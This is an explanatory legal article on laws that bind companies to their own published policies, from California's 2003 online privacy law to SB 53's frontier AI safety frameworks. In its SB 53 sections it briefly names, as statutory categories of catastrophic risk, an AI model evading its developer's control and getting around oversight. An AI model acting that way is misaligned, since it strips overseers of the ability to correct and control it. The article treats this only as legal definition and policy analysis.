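# Laws requiring companies to comply with their own published policies: from California's online privacy law to frontier AI statutes

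## How a law binds a company to its own policy

Some American laws require a company to publish its own policy on a subject and make it unlawful for the company to depart from that policy. Most laws that regulate companies instead set the standard themselves, such as a cap on lead in paint, and penalise companies that miss it. California applied the first design to websites in 2003 with the California Online Privacy Protection Act (CalOPPA), and to the companies that build the most powerful AI systems in 2025 with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act), in force from 1 January 2027, follows the same pattern.

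### The parts of the design

A law of this kind requires a company to write and publish a policy, lists the topics the policy must cover, and includes a comply-with clause, which makes it a violation of law for the company to depart from its own policy. In SB 53, one sentence contains both the duty and the clause. A large AI developer "shall write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. The section lists ten topics the framework must cover but lets the developer decide most of what to say about them. For example, a developer must describe how it approaches the use of outside assessors, but the section does not set a number of assessments or a passing standard.

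A company can break the duty to write a policy without mishandling any data. The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) requires a company that holds biometric data, such as fingerprints or face scans, to publish a schedule for destroying it and then comply with that schedule. In November 2022 an Illinois appeals court ruled that an employer, J&M Plating, had violated the act simply by having no schedule until four years after it first held its workers' fingerprints. As Data Protection Report's *BIPA and the record retention requirement* (2022) pointed out, the court did not find that the firm had kept any fingerprint too long.

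Each of these laws is a statute, which the U.S. Courts' *Glossary of Legal Terms* defines as a law passed by a legislature. A company's legal risk under a statute depends on who may sue and what remedies they may seek. The usual plaintiff is the attorney general, the state's chief lawyer. *Consumer Protection 101*, from the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), lists the remedies available to that office. They include injunctions, which are court orders to do something or stop doing it, and civil penalties, which a company pays to the government without being convicted of a crime.

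Some statutes also create a private right of action, which lets the people affected sue. In Illinois, a successful plaintiff recovers at least $1,000 for a negligent violation and at least $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. California did not create a private right of action against AI developers, and only the attorney general may sue for the penalty under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. Legislatures can also limit the right to certain violations, such as ones too small to be a priority for public lawyers, as IAPP's *Private Rights of Action in US Privacy Legislation* describes.

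### One shop under four laws

A hypothetical online shoe shop shows how a comply-with clause differs from its alternatives. The shop has records on 1,000 customers and must post a data policy. It posts one with the sentence "we delete records after 90 days", but it keeps every record for a year. Later it changes the sentence to "we delete records when appropriate" and still keeps every record for a year.

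| Law | Policy promises "after 90 days" | Policy promises "when appropriate" |
|---|---|---|
| A 60-day limit | Violation | Violation |
| Pure disclosure law | At most, an order to correct the sentence | Probably no violation |
| Deception law | Violation | Depends on how customers read the words |
| Comply-with clause | Violation | Very hard to prove |

Under a statute that caps retention at 60 days, the shop has kept each record 305 days too long. Its policy makes no difference, because deleting the records at 90 days, as promised, would still have been 30 days late. The shop owes the penalty set by the statute, and the attorney general only has to prove how long it kept the records.

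A pure disclosure law requires a company to describe its practice but not to change it. California's law on slavery in supply chains, as published by FindLaw, requires retailers and manufacturers with more than $100 million in yearly worldwide receipts to disclose "to what extent, if any" they check their suppliers. A retailer that does no checking can comply by publishing that fact. The only remedy is an injunction sought by the attorney general. If the shop were under a law like this, a court might order it to replace its false sentence with a true one. It would pay no penalty, and once it had posted "we keep records for a year" it could continue as before. The supply-chain statute leaves other laws in force, however, and deception law ordinarily covers false statements to customers.

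Deception law punishes misleading statements to consumers. Its main American source is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. The agency's policy statement on deception (FTC, 1983) sets out three elements. There must be a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead; the agency judges it from the standpoint of a consumer acting reasonably; and it must be material, meaning likely to affect what a consumer chooses or does about a product. The agency presumes that express claims are material. "We delete records after 90 days" is an express claim that a reasonable customer would take literally, and it is false if the company keeps the records longer. The FTC does not have to show that the claim actually fooled a customer.

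The shop would still probably pay no federal fine. The FTC can order a deceptive company to stop, or ask a court for an injunction, but it can generally seek civil penalties only after a company violates a final order or a formal rule (FTC, 2025). The maximum penalty has been $53,088 per violation since January 2025, according to National Law Review's *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations* (2026). After an order, the FTC can also seek money for injured consumers, but only if it shows that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

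State law can cost the shop money sooner. California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and Counsel Stack's *California § 17206* puts the civil penalty at up to $2,500 for each violation, even without an earlier order. The shop faces up to $2.5 million if a court counts each customer's record as a violation, but no more than $2,500 if it counts the single false sentence once. The California Attorney General's *Elder Abuse Laws* notes that customers who sue under the UCL can get restitution or an injunction, but not damages or penalties. A customer whose shoe size the shop kept for nine extra months has probably lost no money to recover.

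Under a comply-with clause, a company violates the law by departing from its own policy. The attorney general compares the shop's policy with its deletion logs and finds records kept 275 days past the policy's limit. The violation doesn't depend on what customers understood or whether any of them read the policy.

The statute may still add conditions about the company's state of mind. CalOPPA applies to a company that departs from its policy "knowingly and willfully" or "negligently and materially", according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22576*. Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person or company would. If the shop's manager decided to keep old records for marketing, the departure is knowing, and it need not be material. If a deletion program broke and nobody checked it for months, the departure is probably negligent, and the state must also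 show that it was material. Keeping records nine months past a promised 90-day limit looks material, though keeping them two extra days would not.

CalOPPA has no penalty of its own and relies on the UCL, so in California the shop faces the same $2,500 per violation for departing from its policy as for deceiving its customers. The comply-with clause makes the case easier to prove, and the duty to publish that comes with it covers omissions that deception law may not. A shop that never mentions how long it keeps records has made no false claim about retention, and the FTC treats only some omissions as deceptive. If a statute requires the policy to cover retention, leaving it out is a violation.

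### What vague wording changes

Now the shop writes "we delete records when appropriate". The 60-day limit applies exactly as it did before.

Whether a vague policy satisfies a disclosure law depends on how precise a description the law requires. The supply-chain statute is fairly exacting on some points. For example, a company that audits its suppliers must specify if the audits were not independent and unannounced. A data law could likewise require companies to state how many days they keep data, and a policy of deleting it "when appropriate" would then fail. If the law only requires a company to describe its approach to deletion, the same policy probably passes, and customers learn nothing from it.

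The shop could still be liable under deception law, but the outcome is uncertain. If a statement conveys more than one meaning to reasonable consumers and one of them is false, the FTC holds the seller liable for the false one. A customer might reasonably suppose that a shoe shop deletes records soon after the return period ends. But the policy now only implies this, so the agency may need evidence, such as a survey, that customers read it that way. It may also have to prove that the point matters to them, unless it can show that the shop meant to give that impression. The shop could reply that "appropriate" expresses an opinion, and the agency generally leaves honest opinions alone. An internal email reading "we never delete anything" would badly weaken that defense, because it would suggest that the shop did not honestly hold the opinion.

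Changing two words removes most of the shop's legal exposure under the comply-with clause, even though the shop deletes no records any sooner. To win, the attorney general must now prove that a year was not "appropriate", when the only standard is the shop's own and the shop left it undefined. A court might decide that the word has some objective meaning, or that a shop that never considers deletion cannot be deleting records "when appropriate". Both arguments are much weaker than a log showing that the shop kept records 275 days too long.

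A legislature can guard against this by setting a minimum level of protection that a company's policy must provide, as the Illinois act does. The published schedule must provide for destroying biometric data once the purpose for collecting it has ended, or within three years of the person's last dealings with the company, whichever comes first. If the shop held fingerprints and promised to destroy them after 90 days, it would have to meet that deadline. If it promised to destroy them "when appropriate", it would arguably have no schedule, which was J&M Plating's violation, and the statutory limit would still apply.

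A legislature can set minimum content for a company's policy only if it knows roughly what the minimum should be. A three-year limit on keeping a fingerprint is a defensible guess, but many lawmakers doubted that they could make a defensible guess for the risks of advanced AI.

### Frontier AI and the policies that came before the law

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes frontier models as "the largest and most powerful" AI systems. The statute covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The main developers had begun publishing safety policies before any law required it. In these policies, they name dangerous capabilities, commit to testing for them, and list the safeguards they will add if a model turns out to have them.

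In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher writes that the argument for letting the companies set their own safety policies first was that they understood their systems best and ordinary regulation could not keep pace. The article draws on the work of the Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks changes to these policies. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the major American developers promised governments that they would maintain such policies and adhere to them, but only their reputations held them to the promise.

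State legislators then had a set of documents, and a comply-with clause was an easy way to give them legal force. Deception law was already available, but it fits poorly because its materiality test concerns consumers' choices, and few people choose a chatbot by reading the developer's plan for catastrophic risk. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims about safety are material, which would help a prosecutor, but under a comply-with clause the prosecutor would not need to argue materiality at all.

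Critics and defenders of this choice disagree about who can write a good standard. Gallagher objects that companies now write the rules and judge their own compliance, and expects them to weaken the rules whenever they get in the way of a release. The policy writer Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites for the opposing view, considers SB 53's open-endedness arguably a strength because the technology changes too fast for officials to define the best practice. Both could be right, since officials may be unable to write a good standard even if companies have good reason to write a weak one.

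CalOPPA, SB 53 and the RAISE Act are all state statutes, so a federal law on the same subject could also displace any of them. Under the doctrine of pre-emption, federal law supersedes state law that conflicts with it. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) explains that Congress can pre-empt state law expressly, or courts can infer pre-emption from a federal law's structure and purpose.

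While these laws stand, their value depends on whether companies' own policies are any good and whether anyone punishes a company that departs from them. Answering either question takes evidence from outside the statutes. The same clause bound the shop with the 90-day promise to something specific and the shop with the "appropriate" promise to almost nothing. Even the 90-day promise would have protected no one if the attorney general had never looked at the logs.

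## California's 2003 privacy law and the laws built like it

CalOPPA consists of five short sections of California's Business and Professions Code, 22575 to 22579. It applies to "operators", meaning people or companies that own a commercial website or online service and use it to collect and keep personal information from Californians. Operators of any size must comply, wherever they are located. For example, a one-person shop in Ohio has to comply once its website collects and keeps the address of a customer in Fresno. Companies that only host or run a site for its owner are exempt.

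The act doesn't define "online service", as the California Department of Justice's guide for companies, *Making Your Privacy Practices Public* (2014), points out. The state's attorney general treats mobile apps as one kind. The act defines personal information broadly, listing names, addresses, phone numbers, social security numbers and any other identifier that would let someone contact a specific person. Trade groups argued in 2013 that this covered only what users knowingly supply. The staff analysis in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 370 (Muratsuchi)* (2013) rejected that reading, and the Department of Justice's guide likewise accepts that device identifiers and location data can count. Neither document binds a court. The definition is clearly limited to information the operator collected online from the person concerned, so on its face the act doesn't require a policy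 to mention data that a company buys from a broker.

### What the policy must contain

The 2003 act required a policy to cover five things:

- the categories of personal information the operator collects
- the categories of outside parties it may share the information with
- how users can review and correct their information, if the operator lets them
- how the operator tells users about material changes to the policy
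- the date the policy took effect

The list leaves out how a company uses data internally, how long it keeps data and how it protects data from theft. The shoe shop in the earlier example could have deleted its sentence about 90 days and still covered everything on the list. In its 2014 guide, the California Department of Justice recommended that companies publish retention periods and describe their security measures, but it stressed that its recommendations were "not regulations, mandates or legal opinions".

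An operator must describe how it announces changes to its policy, but it can choose almost any method, including posting the new version in place of the old one. The guide advises against relying on that method alone when a company changes how it uses or shares data. CalOPPA does not stop a company from weakening its policy, though the effective date helps a prosecutor establish which version applied on a given day.

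The act is much more exacting about the link to the policy. An icon must contain the word "privacy" and contrast with the background color. A text link qualifies if it includes that word, uses capital letters at least as large as the surrounding text, or stands out in some other way. Any other working link also qualifies if a reasonable person would notice it.

Under section 22575, as FindLaw publishes it, an operator violates the duty to post a privacy policy "only if the operator fails to post its policy within 30 days" of being notified. A company can therefore go years without a policy, post one within 30 days of a notice, and owe nothing for the earlier period. The section doesn't specify who must send the notice.

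A company that has already posted a policy gets no such grace period for breaking it. Soon after the act passed, IRMI, a publisher for risk managers, warned that a company without a proper policy was in trouble, while one that had such a policy became liable for "honest mistakes" in following it.

### Breaking a posted policy

The comply-with clause, in Section 22576, applies only to departures that are either knowing and willful or negligent and material. Under it, a company must follow all "the provisions of its posted privacy policy" (text from Public.Law), including promises the act never required, such as the shop's 90-day promise.

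The state-of-mind conditions also excuse an operator that departs from its policy despite taking reasonable care. Suppose a policy promises never to share customer records, and a thief breaks through well-maintained security and copies them. Even if a court treated the theft as a departure from the policy, the operator would not have acted knowingly or negligently.

CalOPPA does not limit what data an operator may collect or sell. A website can collect information about its visitors' health problems and sell it to advertisers without violating the act if its policy discloses the categories of data and of buyers and the website follows that policy. Other laws may forbid the sale.

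The act also doesn't assign any regulator to read policies, and operators don't file them with anyone, so a prosecutor usually needs some outside reason to look. The attorney general later posted an online form for consumers to report a missing, hidden or broken policy, which the law firm Arent Fox covered under the headline *California Attorney General Crowdsources Privacy Policing to Consumers*. Cities can't add stricter posting rules, because section 22578 overrides local laws on posting privacy policies.

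### Penalties and how courts count violations

CalOPPA's penalty comes from the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which bans any "unlawful, unfair, or fraudulent business act", as the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2004) summarized it. A business practice that violates another statute is "unlawful", so prosecutors can treat it as unfair competition.

That gives CalOPPA more potential enforcers than SB 53, under which only the attorney general can seek the penalty. The UCL also lets district attorneys, the city attorneys of the largest cities and some county lawyers sue for penalties, according to Counsel Stack.

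When CalOPPA passed, the UCL let anyone sue on behalf of the general public, even if they had suffered no harm. IRMI predicted "a flurry of lawsuits". But in November 2004, four months after CalOPPA took effect, California voters approved Proposition 64, which restricted private UCL suits to people who had lost money or property. Customers seldom lose either when a company breaks a privacy promise, so most of the people CalOPPA protects were left with no practical way to enforce it through the UCL.

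In a public prosecution, the UCL's $2,500 maximum applies to each violation, but neither statute defines a single violation when a company breaks its privacy policy. A court could count by policy, by customer, or by each time the company mishandled a record. Cases about other kinds of misconduct show how much the count affects the penalty. In *California v. Johnson & Johnson* (Justia), a trial court found 153,351 violations of the UCL and 121,844 of the state's false advertising law in misleading communications about pelvic mesh implants. At $1,250 each, the penalties came to nearly $344 million. The appeals court found only one error and reduced the total to about $302 million.

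Judges can also offset a high number of violations with a low penalty for each. In a 2024 decision about Ashford University, an online college that misled prospective students, the appeals court allowed the trial judge to count every misleading sales call, even when several calls went to the same person. The judge had set the penalty at $9 a call, according to the law firm Severson.

Suppose the shoe shop promised not to share its 1,000 customers' records and then sent each record to advertisers five times. Counting each disclosure as a violation gives 5,000 violations and a maximum penalty of $12.5 million, five times the maximum if each customer counts as one violation. At Ashford's rate, the shop would pay $45,000.

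The comply-with clause probably helps the prosecutor in this argument. Johnson & Johnson and Ashford repeated their misleading statements to many people, but a website posts its policy once, so a company accused of deception could argue that it made only one statement. Under section 22576, the shop broke its policy every time it sent out a record.

### What the author of the 2003 law expected

Joe Simitian, a member of the California Assembly from Palo Alto, needed two attempts to pass the 2003 law. His first bill, AB 2297, passed the Assembly 41 to 26 in 2002, but Governor Gray Davis vetoed it. It would have required companies to post a privacy policy, comply with it, and notify everyone who might be affected whenever they breached it. Insurers objected that the notices would give trial lawyers a list of potential clients and that the bill treated harmless slips like serious breaches (Insurance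 Journal, 2002).

Simitian redrafted the bill to meet the governor's concerns and reintroduced it as AB 68. CalOPPA as enacted does not require companies to notify people about breaches, and it does not cover careless departures from a policy unless they are material, so it largely answered both of the insurers' complaints. Online businesses still fought it. The internet provider AOL made stopping the bill its "number one priority", according to Simitian. The president of the Information Technology Association of America, a trade group, asked Davis for another veto, warning that conflicting state laws could force websites to post a separate notice for each state. The Assembly's final vote was 42 to 32, according to Plural Policy, one more than the 41 votes needed to pass a bill in the 80-member house. Davis signed it in October 2003.

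Joe Simitian described the law's goal in his office's *Simitian Online Privacy Bill Becomes Law* (2003): "Make sure online users know what their privacy protections are", and make sure companies honor them. Many people were refusing to shop online because they worried about their financial information. He argued that they would be more comfortable buying if they could rely on a posted policy, and that online commerce would then grow. He also wanted a remedy in state law, because the only sure recourse at the time was "to literally make a federal case of the matter".

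The legislature stated a narrower purpose, which was to improve consumers' knowledge of whether websites might disclose, sell or share their information. Neither statement includes a plan for making the policies themselves more protective. Simitian thought that most online businesses were already "doing the right thing" and that the law would make the others start. But CalOPPA mostly requires a company to do whatever it has promised. A company with a weak policy would face pressure to improve it only if customers, or someone acting for them, read the policy and objected.

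By 2014 the California Department of Justice acknowledged that many consumers didn't read privacy policies, and it offered a second reason to require them. Having to publish a comprehensive policy makes an organization examine its own data practices and check that its staff follow the policy. Publication can also prompt a company to change its practices, and it gives researchers and journalists information they can use. This reasoning holds even if consumers never read the policies, as long as companies write them specifically enough for someone to check.

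### The Do Not Track amendment

California's main amendment to CalOPPA, AB 370 of 2013, required companies to disclose more but did not restrict their conduct. By then the major web browsers had a "Do Not Track" setting. Users who turned it on asked websites and their advertisers not to track them across the web, through a signal the browser attached to every request it sent to a site. Websites were free to ignore the signal, and nearly all did. The World Wide Web Consortium, an international standards body, had been working since 2011 on how sites should respond to the signal, but its members had not agreed by the end of 2013.

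AB 370 requires any operator that tracks people across different websites to disclose how it responds to Do Not Track signals, or to link to a description of a program it follows that offers users a choice about tracking. The operator must also disclose whether other companies may track visitors to its site. The California Senate Judiciary Committee emphasized that the bill did not require operators "to make any affirmative changes to their data collection practices". A site that tracks everyone can satisfy the rule on Do Not Track signals by stating that it does not respond to them.

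Because the disclosure becomes part of the policy, the comply-with clause applies to it, and the two laws together give operators a reason to choose the less protective answer. An operator violates the law if it promises to honor the signal and knowingly fails to, but not if it announces that it will ignore the signal and does so. In the second case, it loses only the business of visitors who read the announcement and leave.

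Alternative bills had done worse in the legislature. SB 761, a 2012 bill, would have required the attorney general to write rules giving consumers a way to opt out of data collection, but it died in committee. AB 370 passed its first Assembly floor vote 73 to 0. AB 242, another 2013 bill, would have limited privacy policies to 100 words at an eighth-grade reading level. It never became law, and CalOPPA still sets no standard for length or readability.

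### Other state privacy laws

Delaware copied California's law most closely. The Delaware Code's *Online and Personal Privacy Protection* chapter makes it a violation for an operator to depart from "the provisions of the operator's posted privacy policy" under the same two state-of-mind conditions as California's law, according to FindLaw's *Posting of privacy policy by operators of commercial online sites and services*. Delaware's law expressly names mobile apps and cloud services, which California's leaves to interpretation. Delaware's law also covers breaches of regulations made under it.

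Those regulations show that two states can share this design without the conflict the trade association feared. In the Delaware Department of Justice's *Privacy Policies for Commercial Online Sites, Services, and Applications* (2016), the state's consumer protection unit offered companies optional wording that would satisfy its disclosure rules. It also promised to accept policies that met CalOPPA's disclosure requirements, so a company can use one policy for both states.

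Oregon's comply-with clause has no general duty to publish attached to it. Since a 2017 amendment, the state's Unlawful Trade Practices Act has prohibited businesses from handling customers' information in a way "materially inconsistent" with what they said they would do on a website or in a consumer agreement. The shoe shop would violate this by breaking its 90-day promise. It could avoid the rule by making no statement, unless some other law required one.

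Pennsylvania prohibits false statements in a privacy policy rather than failure to comply with one. A section of its criminal code on deceptive business practices applies to anyone who "knowingly makes a false or misleading statement in a privacy policy" about the use of personal information. If the shop meant to delete records when it wrote its policy but stopped deleting them a year later, it could argue that it never knowingly made a false statement. A prosecutor might reply that the shop repeated the statement every day it left the policy online. This dispute would not arise under Delaware's or Oregon's clause, because both cover failure to follow the policy.

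Newer privacy laws use a company's disclosures to limit what it can do with data. The California Consumer Privacy Act bars a business from using personal information for purposes "incompatible with the disclosed purpose" for which it collected the information, unless it gives a new notice, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Consumer Privacy Act*. Delaware's later privacy act similarly limits businesses to the purposes in their privacy policies, as the Delaware Department of Justice explains. These rules work like comply-with clauses for one part of the policy. Unlike CalOPPA, the newer laws also give people rights that a company's policy can't take away, such as the right to opt out of the sale of their data.

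### Platforms and their own terms of service

European legislators have applied a related design to online platforms' terms of service. Governments had a reason to let companies write these rules, because a law listing which lawful posts a platform must delete would be a form of state censorship. In 2022, British ministers dropped a plan to make the largest platforms address lawful but harmful content seen by adults, and chose instead to make platforms enforce their own terms.

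Article 14 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to set out in their terms any restrictions on what users post, and to apply them "in a diligent, objective and proportionate manner" with regard to users' fundamental rights. This is only partly a comply-with clause. A platform that bans harassment but ignores every report of it is not being diligent, so its own rule binds it to some extent. But the platform must also meet a standard outside its terms. Deleting a news photograph could follow a platform's terms exactly and still be disproportionate, in which case the platform would breach the article by following its own policy. The European Commission can fine the largest platforms up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, while CalOPPA has no equivalent regulator or penalty.

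The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 comes closer to a true comply-with clause. Section 71 bars Category 1 services, broadly the largest social platforms, from removing users' posts or banning users "except in accordance with the terms of service". There are some exceptions, such as removals needed to meet the act's duties on illegal content. If a platform states in its terms that it will take down a certain kind of content, section 72 requires it to do so. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

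Both sections, however, require "proportionate systems and processes" designed to produce these results, not the right result in every case. If a platform's moderators wrongly delete one post, the platform has departed from its terms without necessarily breaking the law. Ofcom would have to show that the moderation system was inadequate, which requires access to the company's internal records and staff, and the act gives Ofcom powers to demand both. A California prosecutor enforcing CalOPPA has to find a departure from the policy first, but can in principle build a case on a single deliberate one.

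## What California's SB 53 requires of AI developers

SB 53 applies CalOPPA's design to far fewer companies. It covers frontier developers, which have trained or started to train a frontier model. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The definitions in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the full act, block some obvious workarounds. A developer must include its affiliates' revenue, so a large company can't avoid these duties by training its models in a small subsidiary. It must also count the computing power used to modify a model after the first training run.

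The act deals only with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder or theft. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice to thousands of separate patients falls outside the definition, even if more than 50 of them die.

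### What the framework must describe

Section 22757.12 requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten topics. In the order Public.Law gives them, they are:

- incorporating national standards, international standards and industry best practices
- setting thresholds for when a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing whether a model has reached them
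- applying safeguards based on those assessments
- reviewing the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company
- using outside assessors
- updating the framework
- protecting unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from theft or tampering
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure through internal governance that these processes happen
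- managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

A threshold is usually a description of a dangerous ability. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI wrote that a model would cross the company's high-risk threshold if it could "meaningfully help novices create known biological threats." The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted this passage in July 2025.

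SB 53 requires developers to describe their approach but lets them choose their own thresholds and safeguards. One developer could set its biological threshold at helping a novice and promise to withhold any model that crosses it. Another could meet the same requirement by setting the threshold at helping a trained virologist and promising only that senior staff will discuss the result. In its September 2025 analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they assess and manage these risks.

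For some of the topics a framework must cover, merely stating whether the developer does something is probably not enough. A developer could probably comply by stating that it uses no outside assessors. But the act defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". If a developer stated that it had no thresholds and no safeguards, the attorney general could argue that it had no protocols and so had not published a framework. On that reading, the act would set a minimum for a framework's content, though a very low one.

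The July draft of the bill contained several requirements that the final text omits. Developers had to describe their protocols "in specific detail", and the committee's amendments added the actions a developer would take on reaching each threshold. The draft also required developers to disclose how far outsiders could reproduce their risk assessments. In September, three business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, told the committee that they appreciated the change in the level of detail.

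### Breaking the framework

The same July draft would have required developers to "write, implement" and publish a policy, but it did not include the words "comply with". The bill included those words by 2 September, according to a floor analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The addition matters because a developer that sets up a testing program and then skips one test has arguably implemented its policy but has not complied with it.

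Unlike CalOPPA, SB 53 does not make a violation of its comply-with clause depend on the developer's state of mind. Suppose a developer promises to finish testing each model for help with biological weapons at least two weeks before release, and a scheduling error leaves only ten days. Under CalOPPA's conditions, the state would have to show that the error was negligent and that the departure from the policy was material. As SB 53 is written, the developer has violated the law even if it took reasonable care. A court could still read a materiality condition into the clause, although the legislature wrote "materially" into the ban on false statements in the same section, which suggests that it left the word out of the comply-with clause on purpose.

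That ban covers any materially false or misleading statement by a frontier developer about the catastrophic risks of its models or how it manages them. Large developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. The ban doesn't apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

The good-faith exception covers only statements. If a developer runs a test late but announces that it finished every test on time, relying on a log that a software fault had corrupted, the announcement is probably lawful, but the late test is still a violation.

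The comply-with clause also affects whistleblower protection. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report violations of law. An expert group that advised the state on frontier AI pointed out that releasing a model without following the company's own safety policy might not violate any law, so an employee who reported it could have had no protection. SB 53 makes it unlawful for a company to depart from its policy, so the general law should cover employees who report it.

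SB 53 adds protections, such as an anonymous reporting process inside each large developer, but only for employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Lawmakers removed contractors from these protections in the summer of 2025. The committee noted that this excludes outside auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses. They are among the people most likely to notice that a developer has skipped a promised test.

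### Changing the framework

A large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't need approval for the change, and the new version may be weaker than the old one.

A developer has 30 days after changing its framework to publish the new version, so it can make the change before it tells the public. Suppose it drops its two-week testing rule on 1 March, releases an untested model on 2 March, and publishes the new framework on 31 March. It could argue that it complied with the framework in force on the day of release. The attorney general could reply that the act requires a developer to comply with its published framework, which was still the old version that day. The section doesn't specify which version applies between the change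 and its publication. Once the new version is published, it clearly governs later releases.

The main burden on a developer that weakens its framework is having to justify the change, and the act sets no standard for the justification. "We revised our testing schedule to reflect operational experience" might be enough. A developer that gave a false reason could violate the ban on misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, but proving this would probably require internal documents or a whistleblower.

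### Reports on models and incidents

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report mostly covers basic facts, such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize the catastrophic risk assessments they made under their frameworks, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took to fulfill the frameworks. They can include all this in the "system card" that many of them already publish with a model.

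Outsiders can compare these reports with the developer's framework. If the framework promises an outside assessment and the report shows that no outsider took part, anyone can see that the developer departed from the framework. But the comparison is only as useful as the framework, because developers need only summarize the assessments they conducted under it. The July draft would also have required them to explain why they released the model and to disclose any limits they had placed on outside assessors.

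A company doesn't need to publish a transparency report for a model it uses only internally. Instead, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. A developer that makes no assessment has nothing to summarize, unless it promised an assessment in its framework.

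The public can't obtain these summaries because the act exempts them from California's public records law and limits access to staff who need to know. The act allows the office to share reports of safety incidents with other parts of government, but it has no matching provision for internal-use summaries. It is unclear whether the attorney general would routinely see them.

All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, whereas any theft counted in the July draft.

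### Redactions

A developer may redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it redacted and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

A developer must comply with its whole framework, including the parts that the public can't read. If it redacts the test score at which it would withhold a model, it is still bound by that score, but outsiders can't tell whether a released model exceeded it. The act does not automatically entitle the attorney general to the full text, so the office would have to demand it during an investigation or lawsuit.

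### Penalties

Under section 22757.15, the attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer, depending on the violation's severity. According to Public.Law, violations include failing to publish or submit a compliant document, making a prohibited statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to comply with the developer's own framework. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Like CalOPPA, the act doesn't define what counts as a single violation, so ten skipped tests on one model could count as one violation or ten.

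SB 53's penalty section does not cover every breach of the law. A large developer that skips its yearly review faces no penalty under the section unless its framework promised the review. Smaller frontier developers face no penalty under the section at all, even though they must publish transparency reports and avoid false statements. A prosecutor could try to treat these breaches as "unlawful" business practices under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), because SB 53 leaves remedies under existing law in place. The maximum penalty would then be $2,500 per violation.

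The July draft had a separate penalty for each level of seriousness:

- up to $10,000 for an unknowing violation that created no material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe, with 30 days to correct a first violation
- up to $100,000 for a violation that was either knowing or dangerous, but not both
- up to $1 million for a first violation that was both knowing and dangerous, and up to $10 million for each later one

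The final version cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, as the committee said, but only for companies that repeatedly and knowingly endanger people. The maximum stayed at $1 million for a first offense of that kind and rose a hundredfold, to $1 million, for a harmless mistake. A court would be unlikely to impose $1 million for a late document, because the amount must reflect severity. Still, the business groups objected to the size of the fine "for a possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations, which the final act does not give developers.

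The state's Department of Justice estimated that enforcing the 2 September version of the bill would cost it about $2 million a year for eight positions and outside consultants, and told legislators that it couldn't absorb the expense. That version required the attorney general to collect incident reports, a job the final act gives to the Office of Emergency Services.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, had proposed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, a year earlier. It also required developers to write a safety protocol, publish it and ensure that it was "implemented as written". But regardless of their own protocols, it barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon.

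SB 1047 also set minimum content for the protocol. The protections had to be good enough, if they worked, to meet a duty of reasonable care. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the protocol also had to state its requirements "in an objective manner", with enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed them. A promise to test models "when appropriate" would have violated that rule, which has no equivalent in SB 53.

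SB 1047 would also have used company policies as evidence of whether a developer had taken reasonable care. A court could have considered how good the developer's protocol was, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with competitors' protocols. A weak protocol would therefore have counted against the developer, whereas a weak framework under SB 53 just makes compliance easier.

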